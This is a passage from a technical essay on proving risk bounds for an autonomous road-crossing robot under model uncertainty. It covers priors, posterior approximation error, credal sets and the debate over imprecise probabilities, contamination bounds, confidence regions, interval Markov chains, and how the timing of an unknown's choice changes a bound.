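| Credence in M1 and M2 | Average risk | Credence in a risk below 5%, by Markov | Credence in a risk below 5%, from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
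| 1 and 0 | 1.0% | at least 80% | 100% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.9% | at least 63% | 95% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 9.6% | no information | 50% |

The conversion is very conservative because the inequality must hold even in the worst case for a given average, where the safe models have no risk and the others have a risk of exactly ε. For the conversion to give 95 percent confidence that the risk is at most 5 percent, the average risk would have to be at most 0.05 · 0.05, or 0.25 percent. No prior over M1 and M2 achieves this, because even M1 has a risk of 1.0 percent.

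With two models, the developers can read the answer directly from the prior and don't need Markov's inequality. The inequality is useful when there are too many models to examine individually and a verifier has only a bound on the average risk. The regulator should then set the target for the average well below the acceptable risk in the true model.

### A true model with no prior weight

Like the demonic bound, the average can be wrong if the list of models omits the true one. If the real crash probability is 0.03 per crossing, the risk over ten crossings is 26.3 percent, and no average over M1 and M2 can be that high. More data will not fix this, because updating multiplies each model's weight by how well it predicted the data, so a model that starts with zero weight stays at zero. Bengio and colleagues likewise require the true theory to have some prior weight for their bounds to hold.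 They note that, when it has none and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. Here it would settle on M2, whose risk of 18.3 percent is still too low.

One remedy is a prior that gives some weight to every program in a rich language, as Solomonoff's rule does. But the true model may then have very little weight, and a model with little weight has little effect on the average, however dangerous it is. Saad and colleagues also give positive weight to every program, but only within a language of a few patterns. Systems based on language models are limited to the programs the language model generates, which Wahl and colleagues name as a bottleneck. The method in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) prompts a language model for a fixed number of candidate programs and discards any that fail to run.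 Any model that is not among the remaining candidates has a weight of zero.

Developers can also reserve some credence for "none of the above" and assume that a crash is then certain, as in the compromise with demonic choice. If they reserve 1 percent, the robot's bound rises from 1.9 to 2.8 percent. They can reserve up to about 3.2 percent before the bound reaches the regulator's limit. The reserved figure is hard to justify, because "none of the above" yields no predictions and ordinary updating therefore cannot raise or lower its weight.

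### Errors in the computed posterior

Even with a good prior, software usually computes the posterior only approximately. The standard measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of models. Call it η. The risk of each model lies between 0 and 1, so the average changes most if the risk is 1 for every model whose weight was set too low and 0 for all the others. In that case, it changes by exactly η. Hence

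```
true average   ≤   computed average + η
```

If η is at most 0.02, the robot's 1.9 percent becomes at most 3.9 percent, which still passes. If η is 0.05, it becomes 6.9 percent and fails. The error η is added to the bound whatever its size, so proving a bound of one in a million requires a posterior with an error below one in a million.

In practice, η is rarely known. Saad and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the true posterior as the number of steps grows, but this result does not give the error after a finite number of steps. Sampling adds further error. For example, a dangerous model with a posterior weight of 1 percent will be missing from 60 independent samples more than half the time.

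Wahl and colleagues also have a convergence theorem for an idealised version with exact likelihoods and proposals that match the prior. They say the working system meets neither condition. After the first round, the language model has seen comments on how well earlier programs fitted the data, so its proposals already reflect the data. Weighting the new programs by their fit then nearly counts the same evidence twice.

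Approximating the weights can change the verdict. In Domke's system, the exact probability of the data under each model is too hard to compute, so the implementation uses a bound on its logarithm, as described in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026). Suppose M1 and M2 should have equal weight, but the bound is exact for M1 and too low by 3 for M2. M2's weight then shrinks by a factor of about 20 relative to M1's, and the average becomes 1.8 percent instead of 9.6. Bengio and colleagues list conservative correction for such errors as an open problem.

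### Sensitivity to the prior

Even with perfect computation, the objection remains that the prior largely determines the result. Moving one percentage point of credence from M1 to M2 adds about 0.17 points to the robot's bound, so a developer who wants a certificate has an incentive to choose a prior that gives one.

A fixed rule only partly removes that freedom, because program length depends on the language. Suppose a language writes p as an ordinary decimal and each further digit divides the weight by ten. Then 0.02 is one digit shorter than 0.001, so M2 gets ten times the weight of M1 and the bound is 16.7 percent. In scientific notation, 1e−3 and 2e−2 are equally long, so the models get equal weight and the bound is 9.6 percent. Defenders of Solomonoff's rule reply that changing the language alters every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between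 the two languages, so enough data will outweigh the difference. But a translator of only 20 bits can change relative weights by a factor of a million. Data about rare accidents are scarce, and ten safe crossings barely distinguish M1 from M2.

Priors taken from language models have a similar weakness. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* mentions the objection that a hypothesis gains weight if the language model tends to express it in many ways. It sets the objection aside, reasonably for its purposes, because Domke's method remains correct for whatever prior the language model supplies. A risk bound, however, depends on whether that prior is sensible. If a language model had nineteen ways of writing M1 and one way of writing M2, all equally likely, the credence in M1 would be 0.95 and the robot would pass because of how the language model phrases the hypotheses.

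The developers can make their claim easier to defend by reporting the credence at which the verdict changes. The robot's average risk stays below 5 percent as long as the credence in M2 is no more than 0.23. An expert who sets that credence at 0.05 and another who sets it at 0.2 can both sign a certificate that states this threshold, because the risk bound holds for every credence up to 0.23.

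## Model uncertainty as a set of probability distributions

A prior requires an exact number even when the evidence supports only a range. Developers with a few records from similar roads may be confident that M2 is unlikely but have no reason to prefer a credence of 0.05 over 0.06. The third representation lets them keep every prior that fits the evidence and prove a bound that holds for all of them.

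*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means it contains every weighted average of its members. Each member is a plausible description of the world, and none has a special status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee that collectively represents one person's beliefs, with each distribution as one committee member's opinion. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on the subject, considered lack of evidence the most important reason for using such sets.

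For a credal set K and a quantity f, the lower and upper expectations are

```
lower(f)  =  the smallest expected value of f over all P in K
upper(f)  =  the largest expected value of f over all P in K
```

If f is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, these are the event's lower and upper probabilities. Under every distribution in K, the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1, so the upper probability of a crash is 1 minus the lower probability of no crash.

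### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known example is an urn described by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each green or blue, and the gambler has no information about the split. The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of green can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of blue is 2/3 minus that of green.

Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single distribution can justify this preference, because green and blue would both need a probability below 1/3, and together they have 2/3. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* describes another form of the puzzle, with two choices. The first is between a bet on red and a bet on green, and the second is between a bet on red or blue and a bet on green or blue. Each winning bet pays 100.

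| Winning colours | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| green | 0 | 66.7 |
| red or blue | 33.3 | 100 |
| green or blue | 66.7 | 66.7 |

People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue". Under any single distribution, adding blue raises the probability of winning both bets by the same amount, so the preference could not switch. It does switch for someone who compares the bets by their lower expectations, meaning the lowest expected payoff across a set of distributions. This decision rule is called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin).

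The table also shows that lower probabilities are not additive. Green and blue each have a lower probability of 0, but "green or blue" has a lower probability of 2/3, because a split that lowers the probability of one colour raises that of the other by the same amount.

### A range of credences for the robot

Suppose the evidence supports a credence in M2 of at least 0.01 and at most 0.10. Write q for that credence. The average risk is (1 − q) · 0.00996 + q · 0.18293, which rises in a straight line with q, so its extremes are at the two ends of the range:

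```
q = 0.01 :   0.99 · 0.00996  +  0.01 · 0.18293   =   0.0117
q = 0.10 :   0.90 · 0.00996  +  0.10 · 0.18293   =   0.0273
```

The lower expectation of a crash is about 1.2 percent and the upper expectation is about 2.7 percent. The robot meets the regulator's limit of 5 percent without anyone having to choose a value of q.

The program needs no new command for this. It starts with a demonic choice between the two extreme priors:

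```
( p := 0.001 [0.99] p := 0.02 )   ⊓   ( p := 0.001 [0.90] p := 0.02 )
```

The rule for random choice gives the two averages, and awp takes the larger. McIver and Morgan also define a shorthand for choices that specify only lower limits on the probabilities. Here M1 has a probability of at least 0.90 and M2 of at least 0.01, and a demon allocates the remaining 0.09. When the outcome in question is a harm, the demon gives the full 0.09 to M2, which again yields 2.7 percent.

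### How the three representations are related

R(P) is the average risk of the listed models, with each model's risk weighted by its credence under the prior P, as before. If the credal set contains only P, its lower and upper expectations of the risk are both R(P).

At the other extreme, the set can contain every prior over the list. No weighted average of the risks exceeds the largest one, and the prior that puts all its weight on the worst model gives exactly that risk. The upper expectation is therefore the largest risk on the list, which is also the bound for a demonic choice between the models at the start of the program. By the same argument, the lower expectation is the smallest risk on the list.

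Any other credal set over the same models lies between these cases, and adding priors to it never reduces the upper expectation. The upper expectation is easy to calculate if the set consists of all weighted averages of a finite list of priors, called its vertices. Because R is linear, its value at a weighted average of the vertices is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices, which cannot exceed the largest of those values. A proof therefore needs to check only the vertices.

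| Admissible credences in M2 | Upper expectation of a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.05 only | 1.9% |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 2.7% |
| 0 to 1 | 18.3% |

In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) build the set of all priors into the meaning of a program. They treat the program's unknown choices as inputs, run it on every probability distribution over those inputs and collect the resulting distributions over outputs, which form a convex set.

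The equality with demonic choice relies on the choice being made at the start, because a later choice can depend on what has already happened in the run.

The equality also depends on linearity, and some quantities that matter for safety are not linear. One is the variance of the number of crashes in the fleet of a thousand robots. This variance is about 10 under M1 and about 149 under M2, so a demonic choice between the models gives a largest variance of about 149. But a prior with equal weights gives a variance of about 7,560, because the number of crashes could be near 10 or near 183. The variance is largest at a prior close to this one, in the interior of the set of all priors, so checking only the vertices would miss it.

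The wp calculus computes expected values of a fixed function of the final state. Variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected value, so no single postexpectation represents it. Subtracting the square of the lower expectation from the upper expectation of the square still gives an upper bound. For the fleet this bound is about 33,500, which is more than four times too high.

### Programs as maps from states to sets

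Credal sets also describe what a program with demonic choice does. McIver and Morgan extend their board game so that each square can hold several cards, face down. Each card lists possible next squares with their probabilities. The player picks a card and then rolls a die to choose the next square from its list. Each card is a distribution over squares, so the cards on a square form a set of distributions.

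Ying (2003), in *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic*, credits the full version of this semantics to He Jifeng, Karen Seidel and Annabelle McIver. A program maps each starting state to a set of distributions over final states, and the set has to be convex and upward closed. It is convex because a demonic choice can be settled by a coin toss. The probabilities of the final states may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the program never stops. Upward closure means that the set also contains every distribution that reassigns some or all of this missing probability to final states. This matches the rule that any program refines an endless loop. Upward closure adds no distributions for a program that always stops, such as the robot's trip.

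In this semantics, wp(C, f) is the lower expectation of f over the program's set of distributions, and awp(C, f) is the upper expectation. A verifier can calculate both from the program text without listing the distributions.

### Sublinearity and coherence

If a verifier works only with wp, it is reasonable to ask whether every calculation of this kind has a set of distributions behind it. McIver and Morgan give the condition that decides this and call it sublinearity. For non-negative numbers c₀, c₁ and c₂,

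```
wp( C , c₁·f₁ + c₂·f₂ ⊖ c₀ )   ≥   c₁·wp(C, f₁)  +  c₂·wp(C, f₂)  ⊖  c₀
```

where x ⊖ y is x − y, or 0 if that is negative. Without the subtraction, it holds for the same reason that separate worst cases for crashes and delays can overstate the worst total: one distribution need not be the worst for both f₁ and f₂. Monotonicity and scaling, meaning that doubling f doubles its preexpectation, both follow from this condition.

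Ying reports the main theorem, due to Morgan, McIver and Seidel, that a function from postexpectations to preexpectations is sublinear exactly when it comes from a program in the sets-of-distributions semantics. The name "sublinear" can mislead, because mathematicians usually call an inequality in this direction superlinear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* likewise calls lower probabilities superadditive.

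Walley reached a similar condition, coherence, by thinking about prices. In his interpretation, the lower expectation of a gamble f is the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. The prices are coherent if they never commit the person to a sure loss and if no combination of them implies a higher price for some gamble than the one stated. When the person has a price for every gamble, this amounts to three conditions:

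```
lower(f)      ≥   the smallest value of f
lower(c·f)    =   c · lower(f)               for c > 0
lower(f + g)  ≥   lower(f) + lower(g)
```

On a finite state space, these conditions hold exactly when the prices are the lower expectations of some credal set. The last two have counterparts in sublinearity. The first fails for programs that may run forever. For example, an endless loop has a wp of 0 even when f is 1 in every state, but Walley's condition requires a lower expectation of at least 1.

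For programs that always stop, the two conditions agree, and the subtraction of c₀ does some of the work. Walley's gambles can have negative values, but expectations in pGCL cannot. Since wp(C, 1) is now 1, sublinearity gives

```
wp(C, f + c)   ≥   wp(C, f) + c
wp(C, f)       =   wp(C, (f + c) ⊖ c)   ≥   wp(C, f + c) − c
```

so adding a fixed prize c raises the preexpectation by exactly c. One can therefore price a gamble with losses by adding a constant large enough to make all its values non-negative, calculating wp and subtracting the constant again. A bound that a theorem prover derives from the pGCL rules is then also a coherent price in Walley's sense. The theorems do not show that the set behind the calculation is a sensible one.

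### A model that is right with probability 1 − ε

The simplest way to get a set is to start from a single model and admit that it may be wrong. Statisticians call this contamination. The model's distribution P is right with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise any distribution Q at all may apply. The credal set consists of all the mixtures (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q. The expected value of f under such a mixture is

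```
(1 − ε) · E_P(f)  +  ε · E_Q(f)
```

and only the second term depends on Q. It is largest when Q puts all its weight where f is highest. For a crash the highest value is 1, so a model with risk r gives

```
upper risk  =  (1 − ε) · r  +  ε
```

The 1 percent that the developers reserved for "none of the above" was an example of this rule. One can also add contamination to a credal set. If the credence in M2 lies between 0.01 and 0.10 and the whole list is wrong with probability ε = 0.01, the robot's bound rises from 2.7 to 3.7 percent. The bound stays within the regulator's limit as long as ε is at most about 2.3 percent.

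The rule works less well for harms with no natural maximum. If f is the cost of an accident in money, the second term is ε times the largest possible cost, so the rule gives no bound when the model has no limit on the cost.

pGCL already has a construct for this. McIver and Morgan allow a random choice whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing part behaves like a program with no guarantees. Its wp is 0, so the guaranteed probability of a safe finish is (1 − ε) · (1 − r), and subtracting this from 1 gives the upper risk above. They put the imprecision in the program so that refinement remains a yes-or-no relation. Ying does the opposite and assigns a number to how far one program refines another.

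### Errors that can occur at every step

Contamination may instead apply to each step of a task. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a safety specification that covers n steps and a world model that is wrong "with probability at most ε per step". They conclude that if a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model, the system will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

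This is correct on one reading of "per step". The probability of getting through all n steps without an error in the model is a product:

```
P(no error)  =  P(none at step 1)
              · P(none at step 2, given none at step 1)
              · …
              · P(none at step n, given none before)
```

If the probability of an error at each step, given no earlier error, is at most ε, then every factor is at least 1 − ε and the bound follows. But if ε limits only the unconditional probability of an error at each step, some factors can be less than 1 − ε.

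Suppose that a military convoy, missing from the model, uses the road during exactly one of the robot's ten crossings, and nobody knows which. The model is wrong at each crossing with probability 0.1. The formula gives at least a 34.9 percent chance that the model is right at all ten crossings, but the true chance is zero. If the convoy has not appeared in the first nine crossings, it is certain to appear at the tenth.

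| How errors occur, with probability 0.1 at each of ten steps | Probability of no error |
|---|---|
| one fault affects every step or none | 90% |
| errors are independent | 34.9% |
| exactly one error occurs per trip | 0% |

The bound that covers every case comes from a rule for combining events. McIver and Morgan show that if one event has probability at least p and another at least q, both happen with probability at least p + q − 1, and that no better general bound exists. Applying this to n steps, each free of error with probability at least 1 − ε, gives

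```
P(no error)  ≥  1 − n · ε
```

or 0 if this is negative. For short tasks the difference is trivial. With ε at 0.001 and ten steps, the two bounds are 99.004 and 99 percent. With a thousand steps they are 36.8 percent and zero, so the reading of ε matters for systems that run for a long time.

Developers can justify the stronger bound by showing that the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the real ones in total variation, whatever has happened so far. The convoy violates this condition. Uncertainty about whether M1 or M2 is correct is more like the first row of the table, because one mistake about p affects every crossing. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is too pessimistic for this kind of uncertainty.

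The footnote also assumes that the system is certain to be safe inside the model. If the proof gives only a risk bound r, we have to add the chance of an error to r. Under M1, with ε = 0.001 per crossing, the result is 1.0 percent plus at most 1.0 percent.

### Sets learned from data

The contamination model does not specify how to choose ε. A more direct way to get a set from data is to use a confidence region, which is the set of parameter values that a statistical test does not reject. This procedure has a failure probability δ, the chance that the data are so unrepresentative that the region excludes the true value.

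For the robot, assume that crossings are independent and that each has the same unknown crash probability p. After n safe trial crossings, the region contains every p for which so clean a record had a probability of at least δ:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ  ≥  δ
```

With ten trials and δ at 0.05, p can be as high as 0.259. The risk over ten further crossings could then be 95 percent, so the regulator learns almost nothing from ten trials. The regulator would need 585 crossings without a crash to lower the bound on this risk to 5 percent. The calculation doesn't use a list of models, so it also covers the value 0.03, which M1 and M2 omit.

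The number δ then has to join the risk bound. Let ρ be the largest risk over the region. If the region contains the truth, the risk is at most ρ, and if it misses, the risk can be anything up to 1. Over the whole process of collecting data and then running the robot,

```
P(harm)  ≤  (1 − δ) · ρ  +  δ   ≤   ρ + δ
```

This is the contamination rule with δ in place of ε. If δ and ρ are both 5 percent, the combined bound is 9.75 percent, and the robot fails the requirement. Setting δ to 1 percent and ρ to 4 percent keeps their sum at 5 percent, but requires 1,129 crossings without a crash.

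The combined figure describes the procedure, because δ is how often the method fails over many repetitions of the trials. It does not mean that this particular region has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. A regulator who wants a statement about this robot needs a prior, and can then use a set of models with posterior weight at least 1 − δ. Another option is to report δ and ρ separately, as in "the risk is at most 4 percent, by a method that fails at most 1 percent of the time".

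A realistic model has many unknown probabilities. In an interval Markov decision process, the system moves between states by choosing actions, and each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval. If the intervals come from data, each has some probability of missing the true value, and by the union bound the δ for the whole model can be as large as the sum of these probabilities. If a total of 1 percent is divided equally among a hundred intervals, each may fail with a probability of at most 0.01 percent.

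Liell-Cock and Staton work through a small example with hand-chosen intervals in their 2026 paper. A robot has to cross a road in two moves, by way of the middle. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and a failed move leaves the robot where it was. Their program lists the final distribution for each combination of extreme values.

| Success of move 1 and move 2 | At the start | In the middle | Across |
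|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 and 0.9, in either order | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The robot gets across with probability at least 0.36 and is stuck in the middle of the road with probability at most 0.48. Because each move has its own interval, the set includes cases in which the success rate changes between moves.

The number of combinations doubles with each added interval. A second version of the robot, which can also move backwards, has four intervals and 16 combinations, only six of which are vertices of the final set. For larger programs, Liell-Cock and Staton offer two alternatives to full enumeration. Interval arithmetic computes sound but possibly loose bounds in one pass. Gradient descent searches the set for the worst case but may stop at a point that is not the worst. A risk certificate could therefore rely on interval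 arithmetic but not on gradient descent alone.

A neural network that predicts p from camera images can also give an interval. Some verifiers can prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a given range. These bounds have no δ because they are proved from the network itself. The proof does not bound the difference between the network's output and the real crash probability, so the developers still need data to bound that difference.

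### Elga's argument for sharp credences

All this assumes that a reasonable person may have a range of credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person must have exact credences, because no acceptable rule connects a range to action. He argues this even though his opening example seems to favour ranges. In it, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste looks right, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent seems more appropriate.

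His argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whether or not H is true. The agent hears about both bets in advance, is offered A and then B, cares only about money and does not change her opinion of H between the two offers.

The main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets, because rejecting both is certain to leave her $5 worse off than accepting both. An agent with a sharp credence in H will always accept at least one, because Bet A is worth taking if her credence is below 60 percent and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40 percent.

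The next premise is that the natural decision rules for ranges of credences allow the agent to reject both bets. With a credence of 10 to 80 percent, the expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 for Bet A and between −$7.50 and $10 for Bet B. Chandler lists several rules for such cases, and three of them are enough to show how their verdicts differ.

| Rule | An option is permissible if | Each bet considered alone |
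|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | its lower expectation is at least as high as any other option's | reject |
| Γ-maximax | its upper expectation is at least as high as any other option's | accept |
| E-admissibility | it is best according to at least one member of the set | accept or reject |

Elga then considers rules that forbid rejecting both bets. Under one such rule, the agent bets according to the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent, and so must value a ticket that pays $100 if the object is toothpaste at exactly $45. Elga argues that evidence too vague to support a precise credence is also too vague to support a precise price.

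His last premise rules out repairs that make the second choice depend on the first. If rejecting Bet A narrows the agent's credences, she changes her mind about the rain without any new evidence. If it commits her to a plan, or if rationality applies to whole sequences of choices, then she is allowed to reject Bet B when it is offered alone but not after rejecting Bet A. But taking Bet B has the same consequences in both situations, in every respect she cares about.

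In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga withdrew part of the second premise. He accepts that the argument fails against Γ-maximin if the agent looks ahead. She foresees that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee a gain of $5. If she rejects Bet A, she will reject Bet B too and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both. However, the same rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

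Chandler makes a related objection to how the premise values the bets. An agent who knows that Bet B is coming should include it when she evaluates Bet A, but the simple calculation leaves it out. He also objects that Elga gives no independent argument for the main premise and only invites readers to find it obvious. Chandler proves that at least one version of the imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker principle, though the most permissive versions violate even that. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also consider Elga's assumptions too strong. Isaac Levi, an early defender of credal sets, accepted that a rational agent may reject both bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem disappears if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness, like the boundary of "tall".

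The concession about Γ-maximin matters most for risk bounds, because a regulator who compares an upper expectation of harm with a limit is applying a rule of that kind. But a regulator who assessed the two bets separately would find a worst expected loss of $5 for one and $7.50 for the other and might refuse both, although someone who takes both cannot lose money. The regulator could likewise refuse two systems whose risks depend on the same unknown in opposite ways. Proving a bound for the combined program, instead of adding up separate bounds, avoids this problem.

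Even if Elga is right about ideal agents, a regulator can still use credal sets. Elga says his conclusion allows different people to have different credences on the same evidence, as long as each credence is sharp. Ten experts can therefore have different sharp credences in M2 between 0.01 and 0.10, and the robot's bound of 2.7 percent holds for all of them.

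## When the unknown is fixed and what it may depend on

The robot program makes the choice between M1 and M2 once, before the first crossing. Making the choice later could change the risk bound, even with the same two options. A risk bound therefore rests on assumptions about when each unknown takes its value and what that value may depend on, as well as on the list of models.

### An obstacle and a coin toss

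Suppose that an obstacle blocks either the left or the right side of a road, and nobody knows which. A robot picks a side by tossing a fair coin and collides if it picks the blocked side. The demonic choice of the blocked side can come before the coin toss or after it:

```
fact first:  ( blocked := left ⊓ blocked := right ) ;
             ( side := left [1/2] side := right )

coin first:  ( side := left [1/2] side := right ) ;
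             ( blocked := left ⊓ blocked := right )
```

The harm is [side = blocked], and awp gives its largest probability. Working backwards, the last line of each program comes first:

```
fact first:  1/2 · [blocked = left] + 1/2 · [blocked = right]  =  1/2
             max( 1/2 , 1/2 )                                  =  1/2

coin first:  max( [side = left] , [side = right] )             =  1
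             1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1                                 =  1
```

The rule for demonic choice takes the maximum separately in each state. In the coin-first program, the state already includes the robot's side, and pGCL cannot hide a variable from the demon, so the demon can put the obstacle on that side.

If the obstacle is a parked lorry, it can't react to a coin toss, and the right bound is 1/2. The bound of 1 is still sound, because the demon can leave the lorry in one place, but it is no use to the regulator. If the obstacle is a cyclist who sees the robot and swerves the same way, the coin-first program is accurate and a bound of 1/2 would be too low.

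Moving a demonic choice later in a program never lowers a risk bound, because the largest of several averages cannot exceed the average of the largest values. Moving it earlier can lower the bound, so the developers need a reason to believe the unknown does not depend on the steps in between. That reason has to come from knowledge of the road, since a theorem prover will accept both programs.

The Monty Hall game is equally sensitive to order. Switching wins with probability 2/3 only if the demon hides the prize before the contestant guesses, as in McIver and Morgan's program. If the guess came first, the demon would hide the prize behind the guessed door, and a contestant who switches would never win.

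### Two draws from a coin of unknown bias

An unknown that a program uses more than once raises a further question. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A system tosses it twice, and harm follows if the results differ. Write "choose b" for a demonic choice of any value in that range. There are three natural programs:

```
one bias:            choose b ;
                     x := H [b] x := T ;  y := H [b] y := T

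two biases, blind:   choose b ; choose c ;
                     x := H [b] x := T ;  y := H [c] y := T

second bias late:    choose b ;  x := H [b] x := T ;
                     choose c ;  y := H [c] y := T
```

If both results have the same bias b, they differ with probability b(1 − b) + (1 − b)b, or 2b(1 − b). This is largest at b = 0.5, where it equals 0.5.

With two biases chosen blind, the probability is b(1 − c) + (1 − b)c. This is linear in each bias when the other is fixed, so the maximum lies at a corner of the range. At b = 0.9 and c = 0.1 it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

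If the demon chooses the second bias after seeing the first result, it picks 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails. The second toss then differs from the first with probability 0.9, whatever b was.

| Assumption about the bias | What it could describe | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| one value for both draws | the same coin, tossed twice | 0.5 |
| a value per draw, chosen blind | two coins picked in advance | 0.82 |
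| second value chosen after the first draw | someone who looks, then swaps the coin | 0.9 |

For a single crossing, a demonic choice between the two ends of an interval covers every crash probability in between, but this fails in the one-bias program, which tosses the same coin twice. If the demon can choose only a bias of 0.1 or 0.9, the results differ with probability 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 in both cases, so the proof gives a bound of 0.18. A coin with a bias of 0.5 is also in the range, and its results differ with probability 0.5, almost three times the bound. Picking a 0.1 coin or a 0.9 coin at random and tossing it twice usually gives two equal results, while two tosses of a fair coin agree only half the time.

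McIver and Morgan allow demonic choice only from finite sets, so a pGCL proof has to approximate the range with a list of values. In this example, a list of values 0.01 apart would underestimate the largest risk by at most 0.008, which the developers can add to the bound.

Reusing code can also change the assumption unintentionally. Suppose a library component chooses a bias and tosses the coin once. A program that calls the component twice chooses the bias again after the first result is known, so its bound is 0.9. In *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026), each call to an unknown coin is also a separate choice that may depend on earlier random outcomes. This suits the paper's example of a vehicle that can change its speed as it crosses a runway, but would not suit a fixed fact about the runway.

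### Interval Markov chains and rectangularity

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. An interval Markov chain gives a range for each probability instead. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, compare two ways of reading the ranges. On the once-and-for-all reading, each move keeps one probability within its range throughout the run. On the original, at-every-step reading, the probability may be different each time the system makes the move.

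They prove that both readings give the same largest and smallest probability of ever reaching a given kind of state. Their proof takes any chain allowed by the at-every-step reading and constructs two chains with fixed probabilities, one at least as likely to reach the target as the original and one at most as likely. Informally, this holds because the chance of eventually reaching the target depends only on the current state, so the probabilities that are worst on one visit to a state are also worst on the next.

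This result helps verifiers because existing tools for interval chains had been built for the once-and-for-all reading. It does not help with the coin. An interval chain for the two tosses must have one state for "heads so far" and another for "tails so far", each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 that the second result differs from the first. The two ranges belong to different transitions, so both probabilities can be 0.9 at once, even if they are fixed once and for all. Both readings therefore give a maximum of 0.9, rather than 0.5 or 0.82.

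An interval chain cannot make two moves share an unknown, but a parametric Markov chain can, because its moves are labelled with algebraic expressions. Suppose the move from "tails so far" has probability b and the move from "heads so far" has probability 1 − b, with b between 0.1 and 0.9. The bound is 0.5 when the tosses share this bias and 0.82 when the second toss has its own parameter. Bart and colleagues show that some parametric chains have no equivalent interval chain and that some interval chains have no equivalent parametric chain. They work with a combined form in which the endpoints of each interval can be expressions. The tools they describe for parametric chains are practical only for a fairly small number of parameters.

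Interval chains have a property that the shared coin lacks, known as rectangularity in research on robust Markov decision processes. In such a process, a planner chooses actions to do as well as possible in the worst case over a set of transition probabilities. The set is rectangular if the probabilities at one state can take any of their allowed values regardless of the values at other states. (A stricter version applies this to each pair of a state and an action.) With a rectangular set, a planner can find the worst case by working backwards one state at a time, as awp does. If the set is not rectangular, the same calculation still gives an upper bound on the harm, but the bound may be too high. For the shared coin, it gives 0.9 instead of 0.5.

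The two results can be the same when one value of the unknown is the worst in every state. In the robot's trip, a crash probability of 0.02 is worse than 0.001 at every crossing, so the bound is 18.3 percent whether the demon chooses the model once or chooses again before each crossing. The coin has no such value, because the worst bias is 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails.

Even without a shared unknown, the two readings can give different probabilities when the harm depends on timing. Suppose a closed gate opens in any given minute with a probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and harm follows only if it opens in the second minute, when a train passes. If q is fixed, the probability of harm is (1 − q)q, which is at most 0.25. If q can change between minutes, the worst case is 0.1 followed by 0.9, which gives 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. The theorem by Bart and colleagues does not cover this harm, because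 the theorem concerns whether the gate ever opens, not when. Adding a clock to the state turns the harm into a state that the chain can reach, but each minute then has its own range for q, so both readings give 0.81.

### Two brakes with one unknown failure rate

The same question arises with a prior, but is easier to overlook. Suppose the robot has two brakes and crashes only if both fail. Each brake fails with probability p, and the failures are independent given p. As before, the prior assigns credence 0.95 to p = 0.001 and 0.05 to p = 0.02.

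It is tempting to work out the average failure rate of one brake and square it. But the two brakes share the unknown p, so the correct calculation squares first and averages afterwards:

```
average rate for one brake:   0.95 · 0.001  +  0.05 · 0.02    =  0.00195
average rate, squared:        0.00195²                        =  0.0000038
both fail, with one p:        0.95 · 0.001² +  0.05 · 0.02²   =  0.0000210
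```

Multiplying the average rates understates the risk that both brakes fail by a factor of about 5.5. Learning that one brake has failed raises the credence in the higher failure rate from 5 to 51 percent, which raises the chance that the other brake also fails from about 0.2 to 1.1 percent. The error grows as brakes are added, reaching a factor of about 54 for three brakes.

In program terms, the mistake is to draw p from the prior twice:

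```
one draw:    draw p ; test brake 1 ; test brake 2
two draws:   draw p ; test brake 1 ; draw p ; test brake 2
```

Drawing the unknown repeatedly can also make the result too high. If p were drawn again before each crossing in the robot's trip, the average risk over ten crossings would rise from 1.86 to 1.93 percent, because dangerous crossings would no longer be concentrated in the same trips. Whether the result is too low or too high depends on the harm.

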